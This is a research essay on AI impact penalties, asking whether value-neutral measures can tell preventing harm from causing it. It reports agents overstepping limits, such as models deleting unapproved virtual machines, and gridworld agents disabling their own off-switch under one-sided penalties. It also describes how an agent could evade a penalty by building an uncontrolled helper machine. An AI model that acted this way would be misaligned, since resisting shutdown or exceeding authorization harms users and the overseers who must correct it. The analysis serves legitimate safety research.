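# Whether side-effect penalties can separate preventing harm from causing it without encoding values

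## What a side-effect penalty is and what neutrality would mean

A side-effect penalty, or impact penalty, reduces an AI agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Designers write the reward to express a task, such as carrying a box across the room or removing a computer virus. They rarely list everything the agent should leave alone, such as the vase beside the path or the healthy files next to the virus. The penalty is a substitute for that list. If it works, the agent finishes the job and otherwise leaves things roughly as they would have been.

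Ideally, the designer would not have to tell the agent which changes are good and which are bad. Rescues make this difficult, because stopping a disaster can alter the course of events as much as starting one. Whether a penalty can treat the two differently without containing any information about what people value is partly an engineering question. It is also partly a question for moral philosophers, who have long disagreed about the distinction between doing harm and allowing it.

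Side effects are a practical problem for AI agents in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, though the impact was minimal in the cases found so far. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.6 models go beyond the user's intent in coding work more often than GPT-5.5 did. In one internal case, a user had approved removing three named virtual machines. The model could not find them, targeted three others without asking, and may have destroyed unsaved work. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* also covered this case.

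### The agent and the formula

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process. This consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. At each time step, the agent observes the state, chooses an action according to its policy (its rule for choosing) and receives the reward, and the world moves to a new state. One of the actions is a null action, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

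A designer can use the null action to define "what would have happened anyway", but the null action is not always harmless. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing would probably lead to a crash.

Two household examples from Krakovna and colleagues show what the penalty has to achieve. In one, the agent must get from point A to point B as quickly as possible, and a vase stands in the shortest path and will break if the agent walks into it. In the other, the agent must make an omelette, which requires breaking some eggs. Both agents would by default do something irreversible. But the walker can go round the vase at the cost of a little time, and the cook has no such detour. A flat prohibition handles this badly: forbid the agent ever to make the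 starting state unreachable, and it will never make the omelette, however large the reward for doing so. So Krakovna and colleagues put a price on change instead of a ban. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows. The designer compares $s_{t+1}$ with a baseline state $s'_{t+1}$, such as the starting state or the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing. The deviation measure $d$ turns the difference between the two into a number, and the scaling factor $\beta$ sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of deviation. Lindner and colleagues use the same form, with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$, and find that it fits most proposals in the literature.

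For example, suppose going around the vase reduces reward by 1, making the omelette adds 20, and breaking the vase and breaking a few eggs each count as a deviation of 0.5. If $\beta$ is 10, the penalty for either breakage is 5. The agent goes around the vase because losing 1 is better than losing 5, but it breaks the eggs because the omelette's reward of 20 exceeds the penalty. It behaves the same way for any $\beta$ between 2 and 40. Below 2 it breaks the vase, and above 40 it doesn't make the omelette.

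The deviation measure in this example does not distinguish the vase from the eggs. Only the task reward separates them, because the designer attached a large reward to something that requires broken eggs and a small one to haste. An effect that earns no task reward therefore incurs the full penalty, whether it is a smashed vase or a saved life. Lindner and colleagues observe that, in all but the simplest tasks, designers cannot assign a reward to every consequence, so most consequences get a reward of zero by omission, including some that made the task worth doing.

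Their case for the penalty starts from the same difficulty. They split the ideal reward into a task part and an environment part, which covers how the agent should behave whatever its task. The task part is comparatively easy to write, since the designer built the agent for that task, but the environment part has to anticipate everything else that could go wrong. (They set aside accidents of learning, such as a robot knocking things over while it practices walking, and consider only side effects that would remain even if an oracle gave the agent the best possible policy for its reward.) They use a penalty on large changes as a coarse approximation to the environment part, reasoning that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so most large disturbances will make those surroundings worse. This assumption is sensible for a kitchen, but it is least sensible where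 the surroundings are about to deteriorate badly by themselves, which is when there is something to rescue.

### Value-neutral penalties

A penalty is value-neutral if a designer can define it without information about what people want or ought to want. Writers on AI alignment call a category "value-laden" when it depends on human goals and desires so heavily that an agent could not reliably identify it without a great deal of complicated information about them. Alex Turner and colleagues proposed the attainable-utility measure, which defines impact as the change in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals. Turner once included neutrality in a list of requirements for impact measures, and contrasted two ways of measuring impact. The first computes the share of initially reachable states that the agent can still reach. The second trains a neural network to look at two states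 and output how much "bad change" lies between them. A programmer can calculate the share of reachable states from the transition probabilities alone, but somebody has to supply a notion of "bad" to train the network. Turner later withdrew the list as a way of grading measures, but the reasoning for requiring neutrality can be judged separately.

The main reason is that the penalty serves as a backup in case designers try to teach the agent human values and fail, perhaps without noticing. If the penalty relies on the same learned values, the error that corrupts the agent's goal also corrupts the penalty. Relying on those values only a little reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because any errors in the part the penalty uses will still affect it.

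A further argument is that a measure that reliably told good changes from bad ones would be as hard to build as a goal that matches human values. With its sign reversed, the measure could serve as the agent's goal, and the agent would pursue what people value. The designer would then have solved the alignment problem and would hardly need the penalty. This argument counts against a measure that captures human values in full, but much less against one that contains only a few facts, such as that people do not want to drown. The more limited measure fails the strict test of neutrality, which allows no information about what people want, but it hardly requires "a great deal of complicated information".

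A neutral penalty can also miss harms that depend on what people value. Imagine a society that prized human supremacy at the board game Go above nearly everything else. A program that beat the champion would be a catastrophe for that society, but a penalty with no access to the society's values could not register it as one. Defenders of neutral measures can answer that real catastrophes are detectable because they destroy people's ability to pursue all sorts of goals, while a lost game leaves everyone free to switch the machine off and carry on playing. This answer works well for floods and extinctions, but less well for a harm that is terrible while it lasts and takes away few options afterwards, such as a short episode of extreme suffering.

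### Doing, allowing and the dam

*Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, illustrates the difference between doing harm and merely allowing it with two cases. In the first, someone pushes a man's head under water and he dies. In the second, someone sees a man in deep water who cannot swim, could save him, and does not. The first person does harm and the second merely allows it, although each could have prevented the death. This distinction is separate from whether the harm was intended. A driver who runs someone over without realizing it has still killed, and a person may deliberately let a child drown to inherit the child's fortune. On many accounts, it also differs from the distinction between acting and keeping still, since an actor can spoil a performance by failing to turn up.

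A dam example shows the same contrast in a form that a penalty can score. An agent controls a sluice that lets a river into a dammed reservoir above an inhabited valley. In world A, the sluice is open, the reservoir is overfilling, and the dam will fail unless the agent closes the sluice. In world B, the sluice is shut and the dam will hold unless the agent opens it. The agent has an unrelated task that earns the same reward whatever happens to the sluice.

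| | The agent takes the null action | The agent moves the sluice |
|---|---|---|
| World A | The dam fails and the valley floods | The dam holds and the valley stays dry |
| World B | The dam holds and the valley stays dry | The dam fails and the valley floods |

Both worlds have the same possible outcomes and the same size of gap between them, so a penalty that depends only on that size is the same for the rescue and the attack. The worlds differ in which outcome occurs if the agent does nothing.

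A penalty that discourages attacks and tolerates rescues has to separate opening the sluice in world B, which causes a flood, from closing it in world A, which prevents one. The distinction between doing and allowing can't separate these, because the agent acts in both cases. It separates opening the sluice in world B, which does harm, from standing idle in world A, which allows it. An agent taught to tell doing from allowing would therefore still need a way to tell a rescue from an attack. It would need either the information that a flood is the worse outcome, which is information about values, or some other feature that identifies a rescue.

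Designers can also want quite different things from the agent here:

- **To forbid it to cause harm.** The agent must not open the sluice in world B.
- **To leave it free to prevent harm.** The agent may close the sluice in world A.
- **To require it to prevent harm.** The agent must close the sluice in world A.

A penalty so heavy that the agent never moved would satisfy the prohibition but defeat the other two aims. The agent is free to help only if the penalty for closing the sluice is small enough that an ordinary reason, such as an operator's instruction, can outweigh it. Even a penalty of zero would not require the agent to help. With no reward or penalty either way, the agent has no more reason to close the sluice than to leave it open, so a designer who wants it closed must penalize inaction or reward the rescue.

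Discussions of the doing/allowing line tend to merge two questions. The first is whether a programmer can draw the line without values. Given only the states, the actions and the transition probabilities, and nothing about what anybody wants, could a procedure distinguish the opened sluice in world B from the idle agent in world A? The second is whether anyone can justify giving the line weight without values, which requires a reason why the agent should be penalized more for a flood it causes than for an equal flood it fails to stop. One could merge the questions by defining "doing" harm as harming objectionably. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* rejects this on two grounds. It makes the claim that killing is worse than letting die true by definition and therefore uninteresting, and it misclassifies cases, since parents who fail to feed their children behave appallingly while a person who kills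 in self-defense may do nothing wrong. Such a definition would also rule out a neutral penalty, because the agent could not apply it without knowing what people find objectionable.

People can agree on which acts cause harm and which allow it, and still disagree about how much the difference matters. The philosopher James Rachels imagined Smith, who drowns his young cousin in the bathtub, and Jones, who comes to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Rachels held that Smith behaves no worse than Jones, who only lets the boy die, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Scott Hill objected that the cases do not match, because Jones could have killed the boy or let him die, while Smith had no chance merely to let him die. Warren Quinn answered that the distinction governs how much it takes to justify an act, and that two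 unjustified acts can be equally bad even though one would have been much harder to justify.

Quinn's version suits a side-effect penalty rather well, because the term $\beta \cdot d$ sets a threshold that an action's benefits must exceed and assigns no blame. But Quinn set the threshold higher for doing harm because he thought that people's rights against being harmed are stronger than their rights to be helped, and a designer who borrows his reason also takes on that moral claim. The penalty itself can still be neutral, since neutrality concerns the information in its definition, and a designer can have moral reasons for using a measure that contains no moral information. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, would dispute Quinn's reason because they think causing the flood in world B is no worse than failing to stop it in world A.

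## Why symmetric penalties equate rescue and attack, and what one-sided penalties change

The simplest way to measure how far an agent has changed the world is as a distance between two states, the actual one and the baseline. A distance is the same in both directions: Leeds is as far from York as York is from Leeds. Whether the agent opens the sluice in world B or closes it in world A, such a penalty compares the same two states in opposite order, and

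$$d(\text{flooded};\ \text{dry}) = d(\text{dry};\ \text{flooded})$$

so the attack and the rescue cost the agent the same.

*Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), the first version of the paper with the vase and the omelette, makes this argument for any irreversible event. A symmetric measure compares the same two states whether the agent causes the event or prevents one that was about to happen. *Worrying about the Vase*, an early post by Turner, lists equal penalties for breaking and fixing vases among the faults of a symmetric metric. It quotes Krakovna's remark that breaking a vase is "clearly worse" than saving one. That is a value judgment, which a distance between states does not capture.

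Changing the scaling factor $\beta$ does not help, because it multiplies both penalties. If the distance between flood and no flood is 1 and $\beta$ is 10, the penalty for either action is 10. An agent given a reward of 15 for closing the sluice will save the valley, but it will flood the valley if a badly written task gives the same reward for opening the sluice. Raising $\beta$ to 20 prevents both the rescue and the flood. As with the vase and the eggs, only the task reward distinguishes the two cases, and in the flood case the task reward is wrong.

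Krakovna drew a worse consequence from the example of the self-driving car, where the null action leads to a crash. Under a symmetric measure, the penalty for steering to stay on the road is proportional to how bad the crash would have been. If the reward for arriving is fixed, each bystander the car would have hit raises the penalty for steering. With enough bystanders, the penalty exceeds the reward and the agent lets the car crash.

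### The asteroid

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) proposed an early measure of this kind. As usual, the formula subtracts a scaled measure of impact $R$ from an ordinary goal $u$. It uses the never-deployed baseline. A signal along a wire switches the AI on if it arrives ($X$), but there is a tiny chance that something blocks it ($\neg X$). The AI has low impact if the world given $X$ is much like the world given $\neg X$.

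To compare the two, designers pick millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI that took over the world could hardly leave them all undisturbed. If $V_w$ is the full list of values in a possible world $w$, one version of the measure is

$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

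This is the largest difference that switching the AI on makes to the probability of any one list. The vertical bars make it symmetric. For example, the only variable could be whether the valley floods. If the AI opens the sluice in world B, the probability of a flood is 1 with the AI on and 0 with it off, so $R = 1$. If it closes the sluice in world A, the probability is 0 with the AI on and 1 with it off, so $R = 1$ again.

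Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that people want low *negative* impact, and that nobody can define the negative impacts ahead of time. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth and a laser could deflect it. A low-impact AI asked to aim the laser will not do so, because an Earth that survives is very different from the Earth of the baseline. The designer cannot solve this by offering a larger reward, as they could with the omelette, because Armstrong and Levinstein want $u$ to have an upper bound so that the AI never accepts a large impact in exchange for a large gain.

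Their workaround uses two AIs, Alice, who must output the correct x-coordinate for the laser, and Bob, who must output the y-coordinate. Each AI's goal concerns only worlds in which the other is switched off. In a world without Bob, the laser misses because it has no y-coordinate, so Alice can output the correct x-coordinate with almost no impact. The same reasoning leads Bob to output the correct y-coordinate. In fact both are on, so the laser fires with both coordinates and the asteroid misses the Earth, an outcome that neither AI's impact penalty covered.

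This works only while each AI keeps treating the other as absent. If Alice assigned any significant probability to the y-coordinate arriving another way, the correct x-coordinate would no longer count as low impact. If Alice and Bob were robots that could meet, each would have to find an elaborate explanation for what it observed, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect their behavior to become undefined.

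A more serious flaw is that the limit on impact applies only in worlds where the other AI, Bob, is off, but in the real world Bob is on. Alice could meet its goal by building a robot that supplies the right x-coordinate if Bob is off and does something terrible if Bob is on. The robot would count as harmless because its impact is measured on the assumption that Bob is off. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of a rule under which nothing happens if Bob is off and a nuclear war starts if Bob is on. This rule looks artificial, but they found no easy way to separate artificial rules from natural ones.

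They also describe two ways to exempt a chosen effect from the penalty. Designers can leave the AI's output message out of $R$, so the penalty blocks other routes of influence but doesn't limit what the message brings about. Or they can compare only worlds in which people later announce that the AI's advice was good. In a stock-picking example, people announce this if their fortune has grown tenfold. Both methods require a person to choose which effect to allow. That is easy for an asteroid that astronomers have already found, but neither method exempts a rescue that nobody thought to list.

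### Measuring what the agent could still do

Another approach is to measure options instead of distance. Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, compares how easily the agent can get to every possible state from where it is and from the baseline. Write $C(x; y)$ for the ease of reaching state $y$ from state $x$. In the simplest version, this is the highest probability of ever getting there. In the discounted version, it shrinks by a factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, for every step the journey takes. With $s$ for the actual state, $s'$ for the baseline and $|\mathcal{S}|$ for the number of states, the penalty is the average loss:

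$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{y} \max\left( C(s'; y) - C(s; y),\ 0 \right)$$

The maximum with zero makes the penalty one-sided. The penalty rises when a state becomes harder to reach and stays the same when one becomes easier to reach. The formula does this for each state separately, so new options cannot offset lost ones. If it compared only the total number of reachable states, an agent could destroy one object, put another in its place and receive no penalty.

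Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure the attainability of goals instead of states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_N$, none of which has to be what people actually want. $Q_i(s, a)$ is the discounted reward the agent could collect under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued $R_i$ as well as possible. With $\varnothing$ for the null action, the penalty for an action is

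$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing) \right|$$

which they divide by a scaling term so that the units of the auxiliary rewards do not matter. The idea is that large effects spill over from one goal to another. Spilled paint sets back every goal that involves a clean factory floor, including, probably, the correct goal that the designer failed to write down. In their experiments, Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary rewards at random, and as few as five were enough to make the agent avoid side effects.

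*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) writes both relative reachability and attainable utility as a weighted sum of $f(V_r(s') - V_r(s))$, where $V_r$ is how well the agent could do at goal $r$. For relative reachability, each goal is to reach one particular state, and $f$ keeps losses and sets gains to zero. For attainable utility, the goals can be anything and $f$ is the absolute value. A designer can therefore choose the goals and $f$ separately, and build an absolute version of relative reachability or a one-sided version of attainable utility. The choice of $f$ is the one that matters for distinguishing rescue from attack.

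### The dam in two states

We can reduce the dam example to two states, V for a dry valley and F for a flooded one. The agent can get from V to F by opening the sluice, but it cannot get back because the people who drowned cannot be revived. In the simplest version of reachability, $C(V;V)$, $C(V;F)$ and $C(F;F)$ are therefore 1, and $C(F;V)$ is 0.

In world B, the baseline is V, and opening the sluice puts the agent in F. V can no longer be reached, which is a loss of 1, and F is as reachable as before, so the penalty, averaged over the two states, is 1/2. In world A, the baseline is F, and closing the sluice puts the agent in V. Neither state becomes harder to reach, so the penalty is 0. The one-sided penalty therefore penalizes the attack but not the rescue, without any information about whether people like floods. A penalty that uses the absolute difference also counts V becoming reachable,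 so the rescue gets a penalty of 1/2 too.

Discounting changes this result only slightly. Preventing the flood leaves the valley dry and one step away from state F, so F is a little harder to reach than it would have been, and the rescue receives a penalty of $(1-\gamma)/2$. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, that is 0.005, a hundredth of the penalty for the attack.

The scaling term can make the penalty for rescue larger than the penalty for attack. One option that Turner and colleagues suggest is to divide by the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals if it does nothing. If the goals are reaching V and reaching F, doing nothing in world B leaves both within reach, for a total of 2, while doing nothing in world A leaves only F, for a total of 1. The absolute difference before scaling is 1 in both worlds, so after division the penalty is 1/2 for starting the flood and 1 for stopping it.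 Their other option, dividing by the penalty for some mild action, avoids the problem if the mild action has the same penalty in both worlds.

In this example, the one-sided penalty discourages the agent from causing a flood and leaves it free to prevent one, but does not require it to.

### Experiments with boxes and belts

Krakovna and colleagues tested these ideas in gridworlds, small simulated grids where an agent moves one square at a time. The agent learned by trial and error, with penalties computed from full knowledge of the environment. Each world also had a safety score, hidden from the agent, that measured how well it did what the designers really wanted.

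In the first world, a box blocks the way to a goal worth 50 points, and each move deducts 1. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. A route two moves longer pushes it sideways, where the agent can move it back. The hidden score deducts 10 for a box in the corner, so the longer route scores 43 and the shorter one 35. With the relative reachability penalty, the agent took the longer route for every value of $\beta$ between 0.05 and 2.

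Two rival penalties failed at every value. One was a symmetric distance, the sum of the differences in the positions of the agent and the box. A box one square down is as far from its starting point as a box one square to the right, so this penalty gave the agent no reason to take the longer way. The other penalized the agent for making it harder to return to the exact starting arrangement. After any push, the agent is on the wrong side of the box and cannot restore both positions at once, so this penalty was at its maximum whichever way the box went. Relative reachability succeeded here, which is good evidence that it can tell permanent changes from temporary ones, at least in a world small enough to compute every path.

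In the second world, a conveyor belt carries an object one square to the right after each action. In one variant the object is a vase that will fall off the end and break, and in the other it is a dish of sushi that a person at the end will eat. The agent can push the object off the belt, which earns a reward of 50 for the vase and nothing for the sushi. Relative reachability with the do-nothing baseline gave good results in both variants, but the penalty did not distinguish between them.

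In both variants, the belt moves the same way, the same actions lead to the same squares, and something irreversible happens at the same point. Undiscounted relative reachability gives no penalty for pushing the object off the belt in either variant. The designers counted the push as a rescue in one variant and as interference in the other, and they conveyed this difference to the agent through the task reward.

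### Changing the labels

The same substitution can reverse which act is harmful in the dam example. The two states and the one-way transition between them stay the same, but V is now a world in which a disease still circulates and F a world in which it is extinct. People can get from V to F by eradicating the disease, but nobody can get back if they have destroyed every sample. An agent that eradicates the disease when it would otherwise have persisted has moved the world from a state with two options to a state with one, as the flooding agent did. An agent that sabotages an eradication campaign that was about to succeed has done what the rescuer did.

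| What the agent does | Default | Result | One-sided penalty | Absolute penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the sluice in world B | Dry | Flooded | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Closes the sluice in world A | Flooded | Dry | 0 | 1/2 |
| Eradicates a disease | Disease persists | Disease extinct | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Sabotages an eradication | Disease extinct | Disease persists | 0 | 1/2 |

The one-sided penalty gives the intuitively right answer for the flood and the wrong one for the disease, and it does so for the same reason. This does not depend on the details of relative reachability. Suppose two worlds match in the sense that each state $x$ in the first has a partner $\varphi(x)$ in the second, and every action, including the null action, has the same probability of leading from one state to another as it has between their partners. Any route in the first world then has an equally easy counterpart in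 the second, so

$$C(\varphi(x); \varphi(y)) = C(x; y)$$

and the sum that defines the penalty has the same terms in both worlds. More generally, any number that a programmer computes from the transitions alone must come out the same when someone renames the states. A measure of this kind can track irreversibility, but it cannot track harm where harm and irreversibility come apart.

The argument still applies to random auxiliary goals, because on average they favor no state over its partner. It may not apply to goals that the designer picks by hand, or to a formula that weights some states more than others, but choosing those goals or weights brings in information about what matters to people.

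Real floods and diseases involve more than two states, so a neutral measure would penalize a flood that destroys houses, roads and thousands of lives more than the eradication of one virus. The difference is smaller than might be expected. If a world contains several things that can each be irreversibly lost, and nothing else changes, losing one puts half of all states out of reach, losing two puts three-quarters out of reach, and losing ten puts 99.9 percent out of reach. The penalty for a catastrophic flood would then be about twice the penalty for wiping out a virus, which would be exactly the same as the penalty for breaking a vase.

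A better answer is that sabotage can cause deaths, which are irreversible. If the disease kills people who would have lived after a successful campaign, a penalty with a long enough time horizon would count those deaths against the saboteur. But the same measure still penalizes the agent that eradicates the disease for the loss of the virus, and the one-sided formula does not let the saved lives offset that loss. And if the disease causes only temporary suffering, there may be no permanent loss to penalize.

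Some harms work by opening options. If an agent publishes a recipe for a deadly toxin, states in which someone poisons a reservoir become easier to reach, and the one-sided formula ignores every gain of this kind. It does penalize the permanent loss of the recipe's secrecy, but it would penalize publishing a soup recipe just as much for the same reason. An absolute measure would penalize the new abilities, but it would penalize instructions for making a vaccine equally if they opened up as many.

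### Whether to charge for gains

Turner had criticized a symmetric penalty for treating breaking and fixing alike, but later proposed a measure that penalizes both increases and decreases in an agent's ability to pursue goals, mainly because of the off-switch. People may need to shut the agent down to correct it. An agent that is off can achieve nothing, so if doing nothing leads to shutdown, avoiding shutdown raises its ability to pursue almost any goal. A one-sided penalty, which counts only decreases, would not penalize that increase.

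Turner and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where the agent will be shut down after two steps unless it disables a switch. It can't reach its goal in time without disabling the switch, so the best available outcome is for it to fail at its task. With the stepwise baseline, the agent left the switch alone under the absolute version of attainable utility, but disabled it under a version that differed only in ignoring gains. With the do-nothing baseline, the agent again left the switch alone under the absolute version, but disabled it under relative reachability, which is one-sided. This second pair also differed in the auxiliary goals and the size of the scaling factor, so the first comparison better isolates the effect of ignoring gains. Krakovna's group added an off-switch test to the later version of their paper, and found that with the do-nothing baseline, agents disabled the switch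 under the one-sided penalties but not under the absolute ones.

Penalizing gains was not enough by itself. Shutdown came a step after the agent had to act, so an agent with an absolute penalty that covered only one step ahead also disabled the switch. If the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on and the discount factor is 0.996, that agent's penalty is 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250.

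The off-switch problem has the same structure as the dam example. A running agent can be switched off, but a switched-off agent cannot restart itself, so "running" replaces V and "off" replaces F. Resisting shutdown then corresponds to preventing the flood. In the two-state model, a measure based only on transitions must therefore deter both the rescue and resistance to shutdown, or neither. A designer who wants an agent that saves the valley and accepts correction has to give it more information to distinguish the two cases.

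Turner also gave a broader reason in a 2018 post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*. He starts by treating a bad impact as a decrease in people's ability to achieve their goals, so impact in general is a change in that ability in either direction. For practical purposes, he substitutes the agent's own ability for people's. An action can then have an impact by using up resources that other goals would need, or by putting the agent in a better position to achieve goals in general, for example by acquiring resources or improving itself. The second kind of impact makes a very capable agent with the wrong goal dangerous, and a penalty that ignores gains does nothing to restrain it. Turner's measure is meant to limit the agent's power without any notion of human preferences.

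Rohin Shah, another AI alignment researcher, found it strange to penalize changes in both directions. He pointed out that if an asteroid were about to wipe out humanity, an agent with this penalty could not stop it, even if it knew that people wanted it to. He suspected that no impact measure could at once be independent of human values, rule out every catastrophe and let the agent do anything useful. Shah had no proof of this, but he thought that anyone proposing a measure should explain how it avoids the problem. Turner replied that earlier impossibility claims about impact measures had turned out to be wrong. He also argued that agents under his penalty would take some account of what people approve of, since disapproval can lead to shutdown and a changed chance of shutdown counts as impact. Shah answered that if this effect is strong, the measure is really a way of learning human values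 and is no longer neutral.

Krakovna objected that nothing in the gridworld marks the switch as a command from a supervisor, so it could just as well have been an ordinary obstacle, which a useful agent should remove. She preferred to look for a separate way to keep agents willing to accept shutdown, so that the side-effect penalty would not have to limit everything else they could do. Much of the disagreement was about what the agent is for. Turner had in mind a technical assistant for alignment research, and for such a system the inability to deflect asteroids is a modest drawback. Krakovna thought the point of building advanced AI was to have a large beneficial impact, which makes the drawback very serious.

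Penalizing gains may also fail to limit power. According to Naiff and Goel, an agent can avoid the penalty by building a second machine that it does not control, which can become powerful while the agent's own abilities stay the same. Persuading a person to act on its behalf might also work. Neither method avoids a penalty on losses, because a helper doesn't restore the agent's own lost options. But a penalty on losses leaves the agent free to become powerful, and Naiff and Goel note that a powerful enough agent could change the world drastically while keeping its own options open.

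### From gridworlds to language models

Later work made these penalties more practical without removing the symmetry. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that the attainable utility penalty also preserves options in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live and die by fixed rules. *All's Well That Ends Well* (2022) returned to distances between states. Its penalty at each step is the change in distance since the previous step, so the intermediate changes cancel, the total depends only on the agent's final impact, and the agent is no longer penalized repeatedly for a single effect. But if the distance is symmetric, a valley saved from flooding still ends up as far from its baseline as a valley the agent flooded.

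Researchers have mostly studied side effects in agents built on language models by testing finished systems, as *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes. But *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies the absolute difference to such agents, using evaluators' scores in place of attainable utilities. It therefore penalizes an action that the evaluators rate far better than the cautious default as much as one they rate far worse.

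Other recent work avoids the symmetry by not relying on structure alone. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines collateral damage as an agent taking an action with side effects that the user did not authorize, such as writing to the wrong file or contacting the wrong person. Across 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks and 11 models, collateral damage occurred in 15.2 percent of all runs and in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. This criterion separates many cases that a distance measure would treat alike. But an unrequested rescue is also unauthorized, so the criterion would forbid the agent to close the sluice in world A until someone asked.

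*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) penalizes harm directly. Its language-model agents do favors for one another, some of which risk damaging the work of an absent third team, and the penalty applies when they do. With the penalty, the share of risky favors that caused harm fell from 43.9 to 24.1 percent, a relative drop of 45 percent, while the rate at which agents granted favors fell from 77.5 to 70.5 percent, a relative drop of 9 percent. A penalty that treated harming and helping equally would not be expected to produce such a gap. This one could because its designers had specified which effects were harmful, and it still made the agents somewhat less willing to help.

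## The do-nothing baseline as a test of what the agent caused

A one-sided penalty leaves the agent free to close the sluice in world A. The baseline determines whether the penalty also applies to an agent that stands by while the dam fails, because it determines which changes are penalized. The deviation measure sets the size of the penalty for each change. Designers choose mainly among four baselines.

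| Baseline | State to compare with the actual one |
|---|---|
| Starting-state | $s_0$, the state in which the agent began |
| Never-deployed | The present state of a world in which nobody ever switched the agent on |
| Do-nothing | $s_t^{(0)}$, the present state if the agent had taken only null actions since the start |
| Stepwise | $s_t^{(t-1)}$, the present state if the agent had taken the null action in place of its last action only |

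If only the agent changes the world, the starting-state and do-nothing baselines are identical, because an idle agent leaves everything as it was. They differ when the world also changes without the agent, as when a river rises or someone eats lunch.

The stepwise baseline alone misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt. One step later the vase is still whole, and by the time it falls and breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline and is not penalized. Krakovna and colleagues therefore run the current state and the baseline state forward, with the agent taking only null actions, and compare how they develop. The agent is then penalized for the broken vase when it puts the vase on the belt. The stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason for offsetting, which means canceling its own effects to get back to the baseline.

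### Interference and the sushi experiment

Krakovna and colleagues compared the baselines in their sushi world, where a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry person. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it needs the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Agents were scored from 0 for knocking the dish off to 1 for leaving it. An agent without any penalty has no reason to touch the dish and mostly didn't, scoring 0.8. With the starting-state baseline, agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty knocked the dish off and scored 0. With the do-nothing and stepwise baselines, both kinds of agent scored close to 1. One-sided and absolute penalties gave similar results.

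The wrong baseline, the starting state, made the agent behave worse than it did with no penalty. The dish is whole when the agent starts. Once the person eats it, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the dish, and the starting-state baseline penalizes the agent for that loss no matter who caused it. The agent avoids the penalty by interference, which means stopping a change it did not cause.

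The penalty on making the exact starting state harder to reach, which had failed in the box world, avoided the problem by accident. The agent again could not return to that state whatever it did, so the penalty did not affect its route. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna called this an artifact of the gridworld.

The two-state model of the dam shows what the starting-state baseline does for rescues. The dish can have two states as well, whole and eaten, with no way back. The undiscounted one-sided penalty then takes these values:

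| | Starting-state baseline | Do-nothing baseline |
|---|---|---|
| World A: agent lets the dam fail | 1/2 | 0 |
| World A: agent closes the sluice | 0 | 0 |
| World B: agent opens the sluice | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Sushi: agent lets the person eat | 1/2 | 0 |
| Sushi: agent takes the dish | 0 | 0 |

Only the starting-state baseline gives the agent a reason to save the valley without being asked, which might suit a designer who wants to require the agent to prevent harm. But the penalties for the sushi are the same as those for world A, because a flooded valley and an eaten dish are both irreversible in this model.

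A duty to prevent harm can be limited to floods only if someone specifies which changes are harms. Otherwise, it becomes a duty to prevent every irreversible change, and people often make such changes, for example by eating, demolishing old houses or eradicating diseases. Krakovna added a warning to the interview that an agent with this incentive might try to gain control of its environment to keep it stable and stop people from eliminating options.

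### A formal test for interference

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turned the sushi example into a definition of an interference incentive. They replaced the penalty with a bonus for how well the agent could carry out tasks it might be given later, each of which is to reach some state. An agent that breaks the vase loses the bonus for every later task that involves the vase. To test for interference, the designer removes the reward for the current task, leaving only the bonus. The bonus creates an interference incentive if the agent could then collect more of it by departing from the default policy, which might be to take null actions forever.

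Their smallest example has two states and fits the dam in world A. The valley starts dry. The null action leads to the flood, which is permanent, and closing the sluice keeps the valley dry. Let $p_V$ and $p_F$ be the probabilities that the later task is to reach the dry state and the flooded state. In the flooded valley, the agent can complete only the flood task, so each step there is worth $p_F$. In the dry valley, it has already completed the dry task and is one step from completing the flood task, so each step is worth $p_V + \gamma p_F$. Saving the valley therefore pays if

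$$p_V + \gamma p_F > p_F, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p_V > (1-\gamma)\, p_F$$

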